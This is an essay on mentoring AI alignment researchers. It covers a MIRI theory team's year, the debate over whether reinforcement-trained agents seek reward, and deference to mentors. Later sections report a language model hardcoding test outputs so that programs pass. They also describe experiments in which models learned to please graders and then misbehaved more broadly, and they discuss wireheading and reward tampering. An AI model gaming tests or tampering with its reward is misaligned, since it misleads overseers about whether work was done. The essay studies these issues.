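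*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context. This fits shard theory, but also many other theories. A later experiment on the same network, *Exploring shard-like behavior*, still described the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question. Computational mechanics gives the correct belief for every possible input before training starts. Shard theory in 2023 could predict only the direction of an effect, so a wrong result was easier to reconcile with the theory.

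### Whether mentors should ask for predictions

The case for the demand is that it gives a theorist something he otherwise lacks, a way to be wrong by Friday. The fractal might not have been there. Anyone with modest equipment could have found that out, and a stranger could extend the work without asking Shai's opinion of it. Deriving a prediction is also useful before anyone runs the experiment. A mentee who works through the two-state machine by hand will probably notice that the belief and the next prediction carry the same information, and will look for a better process. (Wentworth's exercise in designing fast experiments trains a similar habit.)

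The main drawback of demanding predictions about trained networks is that it favors theories about present systems. Soares and colleagues required a corrigible AI to build other AI systems only if they also obey shutdown commands. A four-layer transformer doesn't build other systems, so it can't be used to test this requirement directly. A mentee could add assumptions to get a testable prediction, but the experiment would mostly test those assumptions. A mentee who wants to finish something in a short placement may quietly switch to a topic that yields predictions more easily.

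A successful prediction may also have little to do with the reason for developing the theory. The belief-state result looks relevant to ARC's problem of finding out what an AI knows, because it shows that the knowledge can be there in a simple form. But it doesn't show how to find that knowledge without already knowing the answer, since Shai and colleagues could fit their regression only after calculating the correct belief for every input. The owner of ARC's diamond has no such labels for tampering that nobody can detect.

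Theorists who share Demski's doubts about generalizing from current networks may reject the demand altogether. On this view, the dangerous properties may appear only in systems that plan well, and a sound theory might fail on a weak network while a wrong one succeeds. One reader made this objection to the maze work, saying he thought the network was too weak to show how smarter agents decide. He also made a prediction of his own, offering an even bet that a stronger learning system would get the cheese more than 90 percent of the time, leaving little of the odd behavior to explain.

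Theory can come before the systems it describes. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Other mathematicians had also arrived at equivalent definitions of computability by different routes. Theorists with that kind of support can reasonably decline to make predictions about today's networks. A mentee with neither a proof nor a prediction has little besides other people's opinions for judging whether the theory is right.

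Asking every mentee for a prediction therefore seems better than requiring one. If he can derive one, his mentor should have him write down, before the experiment, which claim about alignment would become less likely if the prediction failed. If no claim would, the experiment may still be good science, but it can't test his ideas about alignment. If he can't derive a prediction, he should be able to say whether he lacks a definition, a theorem, or a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. He can start work on a missing definition or theorem right away.

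## Nate Soares and a theory team at MIRI, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 and 2023, a small theory team at MIRI relied mainly on Nate Soares's opinion for feedback and saw him about one week in six. Thomas Kwa, a team member, looked back on the year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written dialogue with two LessWrong staff members. Three of his colleagues added accounts, and Soares replied after skimming parts of the text.

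The team started in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen, who later helped find the error in the resampling proof, joined in May. Most of them were beginners. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and according to Kwa nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience.

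The team's first goal was to characterize the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the worry that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Suppose an AI has learned to plan well and to ask permission before doing anything risky. On an unfamiliar task, it may still plan well but stop asking permission, because it no longer recognizes which steps people would consider risky. The team later aimed to understand idealized forms of consequentialist cognition, which is roughly thinking that chooses actions for their results.

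### One week in six

During a contact week, the team talked to Soares for about four hours a day. If a contact week was five days, the team got about 20 hours of his time every six weeks, over three times as much as with a one-hour weekly meeting. But someone who misunderstood him on the last day could spend five weeks on the wrong thing. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be a greater burden on him. The team also had a text channel, but Kwa said it wasn't as useful.

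Soares remembered the arrangement as a reluctant compromise. Hebbar had shown him some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn. Soares wasn't convinced by the arguments, but found them more concrete than most. When Hebbar suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends, Soares offered money but was unwilling to give much attention. They settled on intermittent attention, and both regretted that it couldn't be more. Kwa had known Soares's time would be limited but joined anyway, because he was impressed with Hebbar and hoped Hebbar and Soares would achieve something unusual together.

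Soares and the team seem to have had different ideas about who was directing the project. Kwa described absorbing Soares's way of thinking as the whole point of the project. Soares wrote that he was not the one "whose hopes were nominally driving this operation". If both descriptions are accurate, the team was waiting for direction from Soares, who thought he was advising on the team's project.

### What the team tried

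The team began by asking how various alignment plans would fail, usually because of the sharp left turn, and how to get around those failures. Barnett thought this went reasonably well, though the work wasn't exceptional. The team then tried to understand Soares's picture of the problem, which led them to study cognition itself. Kwa wrote that most of the time they would examine a problem, decide it was intractable or not what they wanted, and drop it after a few days to months.

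As Kwa understood it, much of Soares's method for deconfusion starts from two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it isn't. The researcher then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. Lawrence Chan told Kwa that a research group he knew had used a similar method to study how to infer what people want from what they do. Theorems show that this is impossible in general. For example, someone who loses every chess game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Yet people often guess each other's preferences correctly. The group soon moved on to computer science theory and experiments, a stage that Kwa said his own team never reached.

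The team used free will as a practice problem. In their example, Asher drives past a cliff and feels able to swerve off it, but in a deterministic universe Asher could not have done so. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could". In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he wrote that he thought giving each intuition its own definition of "could" and stopping there also removes the reason to ask what a decision-maker has to assume about the options it doesn't take. Someone who kept both intuitions in mind might go on to invent a new decision theory. Kwa felt he had become better at examining intuitions but had never learned to find a promising pair, and his colleagues' intuitions usually struck him as "dumb or inscrutable".

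Another commenter objected that nobody can tell by reflection whether the universe is deterministic, so the exercise shouldn't lead everyone to the same answer. As in Wentworth's experiment-design exercise, a mentee who reaches the mentor's answer may have learned only what the mentor thinks.

Gillen's main example went better. He wanted the simplest model of an agent that could improve its beliefs without changing what its goal meant. He began with an agent that represents the world as a Bayes net, because such an agent can replace one part of the net with a more detailed version and leave the rest alone. For instance, an agent that wants a room to be warm could replace the variable "the heater is on" with a description of the wiring, and "the room is warm" would still mean the same thing.

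Barnett pointed out that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Reading a thermometer is useful only if the agent expects to act differently depending on the reading, so the agent needs a model of its own later planning. Gillen tried one patch after another, tested each on small examples, and found new problems. This led him to questions that MIRI had already studied, including how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. None of his insights were new to the field, and many of the problems remained, but he better understood why the earlier work existed.

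### Disagreements that nobody could settle

By the end, Kwa found Soares's essay on the sharp left turn perfectly natural, though it had once seemed vague. He still thought it was less than 80 percent likely to be basically true. He also rejected Soares's claim that alignment is about as hard as other scientific problems people have solved. Kwa thinks the difficulty of problems roughly follows a power law, with a few vastly harder than the rest. If so, the problems people have already solved would be a poor guide to how hard alignment is.

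Kwa raised few of his disagreements with Soares. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, and Kwa believed this had trained the team to disagree less. Kwa was afraid that if he brought up everything, Soares would despair and stop talking to him. Soares therefore had less chance to learn which of his views the team had rejected and which it had only misunderstood.

Soares's criticism of the team's ideas didn't always get through either. One flaw in their early proposals was that an AI may learn a property badly even if people train it for that property. Soares once explained this by saying that someone could train Kwa to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, and Kwa still wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters. Kwa didn't find the analogy helpful.

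Soares also kept most of his detailed models to himself because he thought they were close to ideas that could make AI more capable. According to Kwa, Soares reasoned that a good team could do without the models, and that this team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them. The members therefore had to judge some of his conclusions without hearing his reasons.

Even a completely open discussion might not have settled the matter. Barnett wrote that this may be almost the only kind of technical research that helps if Soares's picture is correct, but that it is worth much less if the picture is wrong. A year without a solution is consistent with either case, since people can fail to solve a problem whether or not it was the right one to work on.

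### Difficulty, sparse contact and missing tests

Kwa thought the problems were too hard for people who were still learning. He believed a learner should succeed at least half the time, and the team succeeded far less often. He thought a research direction in this field has to be both tractable and relevant. The team abandoned many directions that lacked one or the other, and he thought it learned very little from them. He concluded that anyone in his position should have a few years of research experience first. Difficulty could easily explain why the team didn't solve alignment, since MIRI's more experienced researchers hadn't either, but it explains less well why the team often couldn't tell which direction to try.

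Sparse contact explains some of that. Barnett believed the team had often lost several months at a time on work Soares didn't consider promising. It later seemed to him that Soares had seen understanding cognition as the goal from the beginning, but Barnett didn't remember it that way. He guessed that Soares had wanted to test the team's research taste, or had thought that telling people what to do works badly. Around June 2023 the team finally understood what Soares wanted and began to learn specific methods from him, but for Barnett this was too late. Gillen, who had joined only in May, found the last few months of mentoring "incredibly valuable", because Soares looked at their research and pointed out where it was going wrong.

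Gillen estimated that communication problems had slowed the project by a factor of about two. On that estimate, perfect communication would have given the team the equivalent of a second year, which may not have been enough. Hebbar and Gillen were more positive about the work than Kwa, who thought they had met with Soares more often than he had. More contact may have helped, but Hebbar described himself as more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems, so he may have been better suited to the project. Kwa had also gone part-time in March, before the mentoring improved.

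The third possible cause is that mentor and team had no agreed test of progress. Kwa asked Soares which projects he would approve of outside the main direction, and they came up with two. One was to build a system with understandable internals that could solve Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks copy a style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. When he returned for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either.

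Soares recalled saying from the start that he didn't see how the projects would help, but telling Kwa to go ahead if Kwa felt he could learn something. He said he was trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results. He added that if he saw a way to solve alignment with small experiments on a language model, he would be doing them himself. The two accounts are compatible. Kwa had taken Soares's permission as a sign that the projects were promising, and neither had said what result would make them worth continuing.

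Hebbar and Gillen didn't share Kwa's complaint about a lack of concrete problems. Gillen thought that turning vague confusion into concrete problems was much of the skill they were there to learn, and that they had succeeded quite a few times. Hebbar's current problem felt concrete enough to him, though he noted that someone can understand such a problem well enough to work on it without being able to explain it to others. That is fine for a researcher working alone, but it gives teammates little to criticize.

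An outside reader could have supplied some of the missing criticism. The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris talked to the team late in the project, and Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard Shlegeris's objections sooner. The main objection was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' for it to expect easy discoveries. The team had shared little because it worried about spreading Soares's way of thinking to AI companies, and before sharing anything it had to work out which of its ideas came from him. Kwa later put the chance that this way of thinking would help make AI more capable at 15 percent, and the chance that it would then spread at 15 to 50 percent, for a combined risk of about 2 to 8 percent. Earlier he would have put it three times as high.

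Soares replied that he and Hebbar had agreed that members would follow Hebbar's judgment about secrecy rather than his own, though he allowed that some members might not have known this. Kwa then clarified that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases, and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. The team may therefore have given up outside criticism to follow a stricter rule than Soares had intended.

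One of the dialogue's coauthors warned that retrospectives like this are hard to learn from because causes are difficult to attribute. With one team and one mentor, nobody can separate these three causes, but the lack of tests probably made the other two worse. Gillen's Bayes net shows that the members could make progress between visits when they had a model small enough that they could find where it failed. They had no comparable way to check whether a model mattered, so they needed Soares for that, and he was away five weeks out of six.

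A mentor who has to work this way could start with a question that he can answer and the team can't. For example, Soares could have asked the team to spend its first six weeks rediscovering part of an older MIRI result. If the team did well, the schedule would probably be workable, and he could learn more about the open problem from later failures. If the team did badly, he would find that out before it had spent a year on something harder.

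### The case for staying confused longer

Kwa left doubting that early deconfusion was worth much investment. He wrote that neuroscientists had told him a scanner that could measure individual neurons would help their field far more than a theoretical breakthrough. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can already measure every neuron, so he thought they should mostly gather more data.

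A commenter called aysja, who studied neuroscience as an undergraduate and graduate student, drew the opposite lesson. Neuroscientists have spent a century collecting finer and finer data, and many agree that they still understand very little. aysja thinks this is because people usually need a theory to know which facts to collect. When aysja investigated whether the whole human cortex runs the same algorithm, there was an enormous literature on the cortex's structure. A paper might report, for example, that one type of neuron is denser at the front of the brain than in the visual areas. But nobody knew how structure relates to function, so nobody could say whether such a finding was evidence for or against a single algorithm.

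They also disagreed about the history of biology. Kwa had cited the discovery of DNA's structure as a case where theory got stuck and X-ray data succeeded. aysja replied that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal", stable enough to last but varied enough to carry information. James Watson and Francis Crick credited him with guiding their search. (Another commenter doubted the reasoning, since DNA inside cells doesn't seem to be a crystal.) Kwa conceded that theory can guide experiments early on, as he thought it had in physics and biology, but he thought experiment and engineering now limit both fields more.

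This is a good argument that somebody should work on deconfusion, but a weaker one for continuing any particular project, since we remember Schrödinger's guess partly because it turned out to be useful. Biologists could also compare his guess with a real molecule within ten years. Hebbar's team couldn't expect a check like that, and its members had to judge for themselves when to quit. Gillen planned to go by how excited he still felt about a problem after arguing with people who disagreed, and to test his competence on similar but easier problems.

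### What the members and MIRI did next

Kwa looked for projects with better feedback. According to METR's page *Thomas Kwa*, he did interpretability research through MATS before joining METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Hebbar went to Redwood Research. MATS's page *Vivek Hebbar* says his interests include AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Barnett moved into technical governance research at MIRI. In MIRI's planned 2026 fellowship, participants can spend the first week choosing from a list of scoped projects and the next seven weeks working on one with guidance, which is close to what Kwa had wanted.

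In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) set out much of what they had come to believe. They argue that an AI able to do large-scale original science will be strongly directed at outcomes, and that training it on its behavior leaves its goals too loosely specified. They wrote each section as a conditional argument, so a reader who rejects an earlier step can still assess the later ones. This drew specific objections, such as that an AI's goals might refer to concepts it keeps refining with human feedback. One of the two later stood by the arguments but didn't think they had changed many minds.

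MIRI's leaders were disappointed with their own research before the team existed. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This helps explain his reluctance to mentor. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and put policy and communications ahead of research. By then Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence. Lisa Thiergart, who managed Gillen and Barnett's report, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

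That June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, a separate group that included Scott Garrabrant. It praised the group's "stellar work" but said Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, gave a more favorable view of the Agent Foundations team, calling it "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency.

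These judgments are mostly about whether theory can succeed before someone builds a dangerous AI, so they are little evidence of whether Hebbar's team was well mentored. The people who made them also share a view of the problem. One reader of the January update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and didn't think their lack of success was strong evidence that the problem is hopeless. The reader compared them to the nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, and wanted more people to start from different assumptions.

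## An inherited assumption: that trained agents seek reward

A new researcher can't easily start from different assumptions, because assumptions usually come with a field's vocabulary and often nobody points them out. Many people in alignment picked up the assumption that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, produces agents that want high scores. Alex Turner, whose team studied the maze network, believed this throughout a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and has argued against it since 2022.

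An agent that wants reward has a motive to tamper with whatever supplies it (wireheading) and to stop people from undoing the change. If trained agents don't generally want reward, this worry needs a different argument, and a mentee who has spent a year designing tamper-proof rewards may have worked on the wrong problem.

### Where researchers learned it

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) quotes some of the field's most prominent texts. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and a well-known survey describes the agent's job as maximizing reward over the long run. These definitions reasonably describe what the designer is looking for, but a student can easily read them as describing what the trained agent wants.

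Alignment researchers also drew on idealized agents such as AIXI, which by definition takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and then reward itself forever, but he doesn't think real training leads to anything like it. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, noted that many classic arguments about AI risk ask what happens when something maximizes an objective. Readers then come to assume that every trained system maximizes its reward.

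Turner described the resulting framing in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. It had seemed to him that alignment researchers saw only two possibilities. Either people write down a criterion that captures what they want and get the agent to optimize it, or the agent wants something else and kills them. Someone who learns the subject this way will look for a better criterion without asking whether agents adopt criteria as goals.

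Turner had worked within a related framing. His best-known theorems were about optimal policies, which maximize reward by definition. He was already having doubts in 2021, when he told the podcast AXRP that maximizing an objective was an "unnatural or improper frame" for alignment. He credits the 2022 essay's argument to many conversations with his colleague Quintin Pope, who challenged assumptions Turner hadn't noticed he was making.

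### Turner's argument

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to finishing its task when it can have only one. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather have someone press its reward button than have the trash picked up. He argues that training usually won't produce such an agent.

He starts with what reward does during training. In the simplest method of the kind he discusses, each action changes the network by the rule

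θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a)

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a) is the probability it gave to the action it took, R is the reward and α sets the size of the step. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely.

Suppose a robot has a single adjustable number θ and picks up trash with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the probability is 0.5. The robot picks up some trash and gets a reward of 1. If α is also 1, the rule raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62. If the reward had been 0, θ would have stayed at 0. R appears only in the rule that changes the robot, and the robot doesn't have to observe it or know that rewards exist.

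In Turner's main example, you eat pizza with friends and like it. Your brain then makes the thoughts that led to the pizza more likely in similar situations, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger too, and you might gradually come to care about reward itself. So an agent that optimizes for reward is possible, but reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. Turner asks why we should expect a cleaning robot to develop those thoughts more than thoughts about the color of the wall in the room where it was cleaning.

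Turner then considers two common arguments for the assumption. The first is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. But evolution selected for having many descendants, and most people don't try to have as many as possible. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a red door, training selects for reaching red doors as much as for getting rewards.

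The other argument relies on theorems that certain algorithms always end up with the best policy. One such algorithm keeps a table of how valuable each situation is, and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead to them. If people worked this way, we would all eventually travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. For algorithms that learn by trial and error, theorems of this kind hold only if the algorithm tries every action, and a real AI that did so would soon destroy itself.

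Finally, an intelligent robot that already cares about clean rooms can foresee that pressing its own reward button would change what it cares about and leave the rooms dirty, so it doesn't press the button. This argument holds only if the robot came to care about clean rooms first, and Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it.

He also claims that a reward is a tool for shaping the network, not a statement of how good an outcome is, so people should choose rewards for the habits those rewards will build.

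The first claim is weakest for systems trained on many tasks. "Put the trash away" explains all the rewards a cleaning robot gets. If the system also solves mazes and writes sonnets, no single task explains all its rewards, but "do whatever the grader will score highly" does. Turner mentions this possibility and replies that training on many tasks also strengthens the habits that each task needs. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which isn't true in general, and in 2023 he added that the essay covers only one family of training methods.

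### Demski's reply

Demski accepts that reward is not the optimization target. He treats wireheading as one of the breaker's "what ifs", which newcomers mistake for predictions. "The point is that reinforcement signals cannot possibly rule out wireheaders," he writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Any feedback that fits the behavior people want to teach also fits the aim of getting good feedback, just as ARC's training data fitted both the honest reporter and the one that imitated a human. He adds that a plan that relied on agents to wirehead would be about as hopeless as one that relied on them not to.

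Demski cites work by Everitt and colleagues showing that the problem is built into ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives feedback only on the situation the agent is in. If a robot rewires its sensor to always report a reward of 100, the feedback on rewiring is also 100, so the robot can never learn from its rewards that rewiring was bad. People could instead give a rating of zero to an imagined case in which the robot has rewired its sensor. This helps, but the robot might then try to manipulate the raters.

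Turner and Demski also disagreed about how likely a reward-seeker is. Turner expected training to build simple features first, such as detectors for edges in an image, and these would guide what the network learned next. A detailed model of its own training would come later, if at all. Demski said he would consider the worry about hidden reward-seekers basically solved if researchers had a measure of simplicity they could trust to exclude networks with such a model, but he didn't think anyone had found one. The simplest program that fits a lot of data about our universe might well contain a model of the universe, including the training process. Turner pointed out that the breaker's argument would count against any training signal, even a perfect one. He granted that this didn't make the argument less credible, but he doubted that Demski believed the implication. He rejected the argument instead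 because it singles out one of a huge range of motivations that early training could strengthen. Another reader thought the argument might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is hard.

It can be true that most trained agents won't seek reward and also that rewards can't rule out agents that do. A mentee who has learned that reinforcement learners want reward hasn't learned either of these claims.

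Demski's explanation may not cover everyone who talks this way. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, gave a talk saying that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. One reader suspected that Bengio meant what training searches for, while Turner meant what the trained system pursues. Turner thought Bengio had also meant the trained system, though he found Bengio's later clarifications hard to reconcile with the slides. Only Turner's side appears in the comments. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) gives the two senses separate names, target states and success metrics. It also points out that once training stops, an agent still chooses actions but is no longer adjusted, while people keep adjusting as they act.

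### Language models and their graders

In 2022, Turner was mostly thinking of robots, and he wrote that he hadn't yet analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders, so it may already have thoughts about them that reinforcement learning could strengthen. For this reason, by the end of 2025 Turner had dropped one of his arguments, which was that a system would acquire other aims before it learned what reward was. He considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, but still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously.

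Language models can earn good scores without doing the job. In 2025, users found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on the tests that check whether a program works. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program, if it knows the three lists in the test, can write one that just prints the right answers for those three. Järviniemi counts this as a real case of reward-seeking. Turner counts it as an unintended solution to the task, found by a model that may not care about the score. Turner's view is hard to maintain because the model has chosen reward without a finished task, and under his own definition an agent can be a reward optimizer even if it contains no representation of reward.

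A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's advice to researchers described an experiment that separates the explanations better. Researchers led a version of Claude to believe that the models grading it liked chocolate in recipes, one style of naming variables and mentions of Harry Potter, and disliked advice to see a doctor. They then rewarded it for following two of these preferences, and it behaved as if they had rewarded the other two as well. A general tendency to do what graders like explains this more easily than narrow habits do. However, the researchers had first taught the model what graders like, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to please its grader but is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

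The same commenter mentioned research that supports Turner's second claim. Models that learn to cheat in training may go on to misbehave in other ways, but not if their instructions present the cheating as a good thing to do. The reward is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself determine what the model comes to value.

Models have rarely rewritten their own reward function when experimenters have let them. In 2026 people were still investigating whether trained agents seek reward, for instance with toy models of how reward-seeking might emerge. Language models often do what graders like, but they can do so for several reasons, and researchers have no reliable way to tell which one applies.

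### Suggestive names

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Turner blamed much of the confusion on words. He quoted an old memo about programmers who call part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understands. The memo advises them to call it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anyone that it does. Turner thinks that "reward" misleads people in the same way, because in ordinary English a reward is something you want. In the 2022 essay he had replaced it with "cognition-updater", which makes it much less obvious why a robot would seize the button that delivers it.

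His list of suspect words also includes "agent", "optimal" and "utility". He estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games", or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, and he thought new researchers were especially vulnerable to them. He claimed that much of the case for AI accidents depends on them. The revised version on his website, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, keeps most of the list but drops this claim.

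Some readers of *Dreams of AI alignment* agreed with its points about wording but not about the case for risk. One of them asked whether an argument by Ajeya Cotra came down to word games. Turner answered that a substantial part of it did, because Cotra leaned heavily on the word "reward", and singling out particular goals would be harder to justify without it. The reader replied that the argument would be just as strong if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". They were disagreeing about whether the argument still holds after that replacement, which is a more specific question than whether the word is misleading.

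Another reader said that by "expectation" he means a weighted average, and he didn't want to prove every time that he wasn't imagining a conscious mind. He thought people should criticize arguments, and object to words only when someone reasons badly with them. Turner replied that he usually does this, but he makes an exception for people he mentors. He tells them which words help him think and adds that they can do what they want. The advice is mild, but the mentee still ends up with Turner's vocabulary. "Chisel", his favorite verb for what reward does to a network, is suggestive too, because it makes the effects of training sound local and permanent, which he would need to show.

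### Cohen's argument about Oxford and Harvard

A reader of the 2024 post worried that senior researchers may have confused two meanings of a word years ago, and that everyone who defers to them now repeats the mistake. Deference can also lead people to withdraw support for a good argument. In a review, Järviniemi ranked Turner's 2022 essay among the best posts of its year, but he later withdrew the review. When someone asked why, he said he felt unsure about the details of the algorithms and had also been conforming to people who disagreed with Turner on related topics. He decided this had been an overreaction and reinstated the review, but added that he considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely.

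The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about a harder case, in which someone has studied both sides. At Oxford he learned to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on the facts ("bachelors live alone more often than married men"). At Harvard, W. V. Quine taught that the distinction does not hold up. Cohen had read the papers on both sides and thought Quine was wrong. Quine's students had read them too but agreed with Quine, and Cohen believed he would have done the same if he had studied at Harvard.

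In "Paradoxes of Conviction" (2000), he turned this into a general argument:

1. It is irrational to believe one claim over a rival if you know you lack a good reason to.
2. You lack a good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing or education, and not because their grounds are better.
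4. Those beliefs are therefore irrational.

Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but couldn't find the mistake. The argument applies easily to alignment. A mentee of Turner's and a mentee of someone who teaches the older view could each study the dispute carefully, side with their own mentor, and know that they would probably have taken the other side under the other mentor.

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay named after Cohen's, the political philosopher Martijn Boot rejects the third premise. He distinguishes what first caused a belief from what sustains it now. Cohen's education gave him the belief, but his assessment of Quine's arguments sustained it, and that assessment could have gone the other way. But Boot admits that upbringing also influences how people reflect on their beliefs. This is the main difficulty for mentees. They may reconsider everything their mentor told them,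 but they use the mentor's sense of what counts as a good objection, so the mentor's framing easily survives the check.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. So someone who objects to a belief by pointing to its cause also has to show that the cause has little to do with the truth. An experienced mentor's word is a good reason for a mentee to believe a lemma, but it is a worse reason to believe that advanced AI will seek reward, because no mentor has had feedback on that.

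A review of Cohen's book in New Left Review also found the charge of irrationality strained, since few people would call their beliefs irrational just because a case they haven't heard might be equally strong. Cohen had heard the other case, so this doesn't fully answer him. Even if he was wrong to call such beliefs irrational, his comparison can help a mentee find the beliefs that most need checking. The mentee also has an advantage over Cohen, because experiments can settle at least some of the dispute about reward.

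### What a mentor can do about it

Benson-Tilsen advises newcomers to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions, to find out which ones, and to gradually investigate those questions themselves. He worries most about background questions that determine what someone studies, because people can go years without asking them and by then have built their research on the answers. For a mentee who designs reward functions, one such question is whether trained agents adopt rewards as goals.

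He also warns about newcomers who respond to every lesson with "What even is alignment?" He agrees the question is important and has no satisfactory answer, but thinks people often ask it because it is the easiest assumption to question, and so avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to tell them. A mentee who dismisses all work on wireheading because "reward is not the optimization target" may be doing the same thing if he can't explain why Demski accepts the slogan but still worries about wireheading. A mentor can check by asking the mentee to state the lesson in a form its author would accept before criticizing it.

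Benson-Tilsen wants mentors to keep their advice abstract so that motivated mentees have room to find new ways of thinking. He also tells mentors not to recommend deferring to a particular person on a key question, because the real message is that the mentee should defer to someone about it. "Trust Turner about reward" would be an example. Benson-Tilsen's own reading advice shows how hard such recommendations are to avoid. He suggests starting with Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, including his "List of Lethalities", and not reading very much more. A mentee who does this avoids many other people's assumptions but starts with Yudkowsky's. Turner considers the "List of Lethalities" a prominent example of the mistake about reward.

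Jobs can pass on a framing as well as mentors can. Benson-Tilsen has suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He guesses that most people who try this adopt their employer's opinions instead, though he calls this speculation. The alternative he mentions is to pay newcomers for one to four years of independent investigation, which is expensive. (A program called Refine tried something cheaper, recruiting people specifically to develop new agendas.)

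A second mentor from a rival school can raise objections that the first wouldn't think of, as Pope did for Turner. But this helps little if the mentee defers to whichever mentor is more senior or spoke last. To check for this, he could write down his view and his reasons before each mentor comments, then see which reasons changed. If only his conclusion changed, he was probably conforming. The two mentors may also share assumptions. Turner and Demski both think the important question is what a network comes to pursue internally, so a mentee would have to look outside both schools to find someone who doubts that networks pursue anything.

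The easiest remedy is to restate a result without the mentor's vocabulary. "Reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward" becomes "changing a network so that it repeats highly scored actions produces a network that, in new situations, picks whatever will raise its score". The part about new situations now clearly needs an argument. If the mentor is instead claiming only that scores alone can't exclude such a network, the restatement doesn't weaken the claim.

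Another reader of *Dreams of AI alignment* pointed out that translation has limits. Turner suggests replacing "optimal" with a long phrase about maximizing expected utility relative to someone's beliefs, but nobody has a satisfactory general account of what a belief is either. A precise-sounding phrase can hide confusion that people would notice if they kept the vague word. A different commenter preferred to ask for a concrete example, as in Wentworth's exercises. A mentee who says that a powerful optimizer will try to take over the world might describe an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and keeps turning more of the world into shoes. The mentor can then ask what kind of training would make an AI want that.

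## Written dialogues and the search for cruxes

Turner and Demski argued in writing, conceded several points to each other, and still disagreed about how much theorists can learn from today's networks. Many alignment disputes end this way. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a method called double crux for finding what such a disagreement depends on.

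### How double crux works

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change your mind about the question in dispute. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, gives the example of someone who supports school dress codes because they believe dress codes reduce distraction and make differences in wealth less visible. If good evidence showed that dress codes do neither, this person might well stop supporting them.

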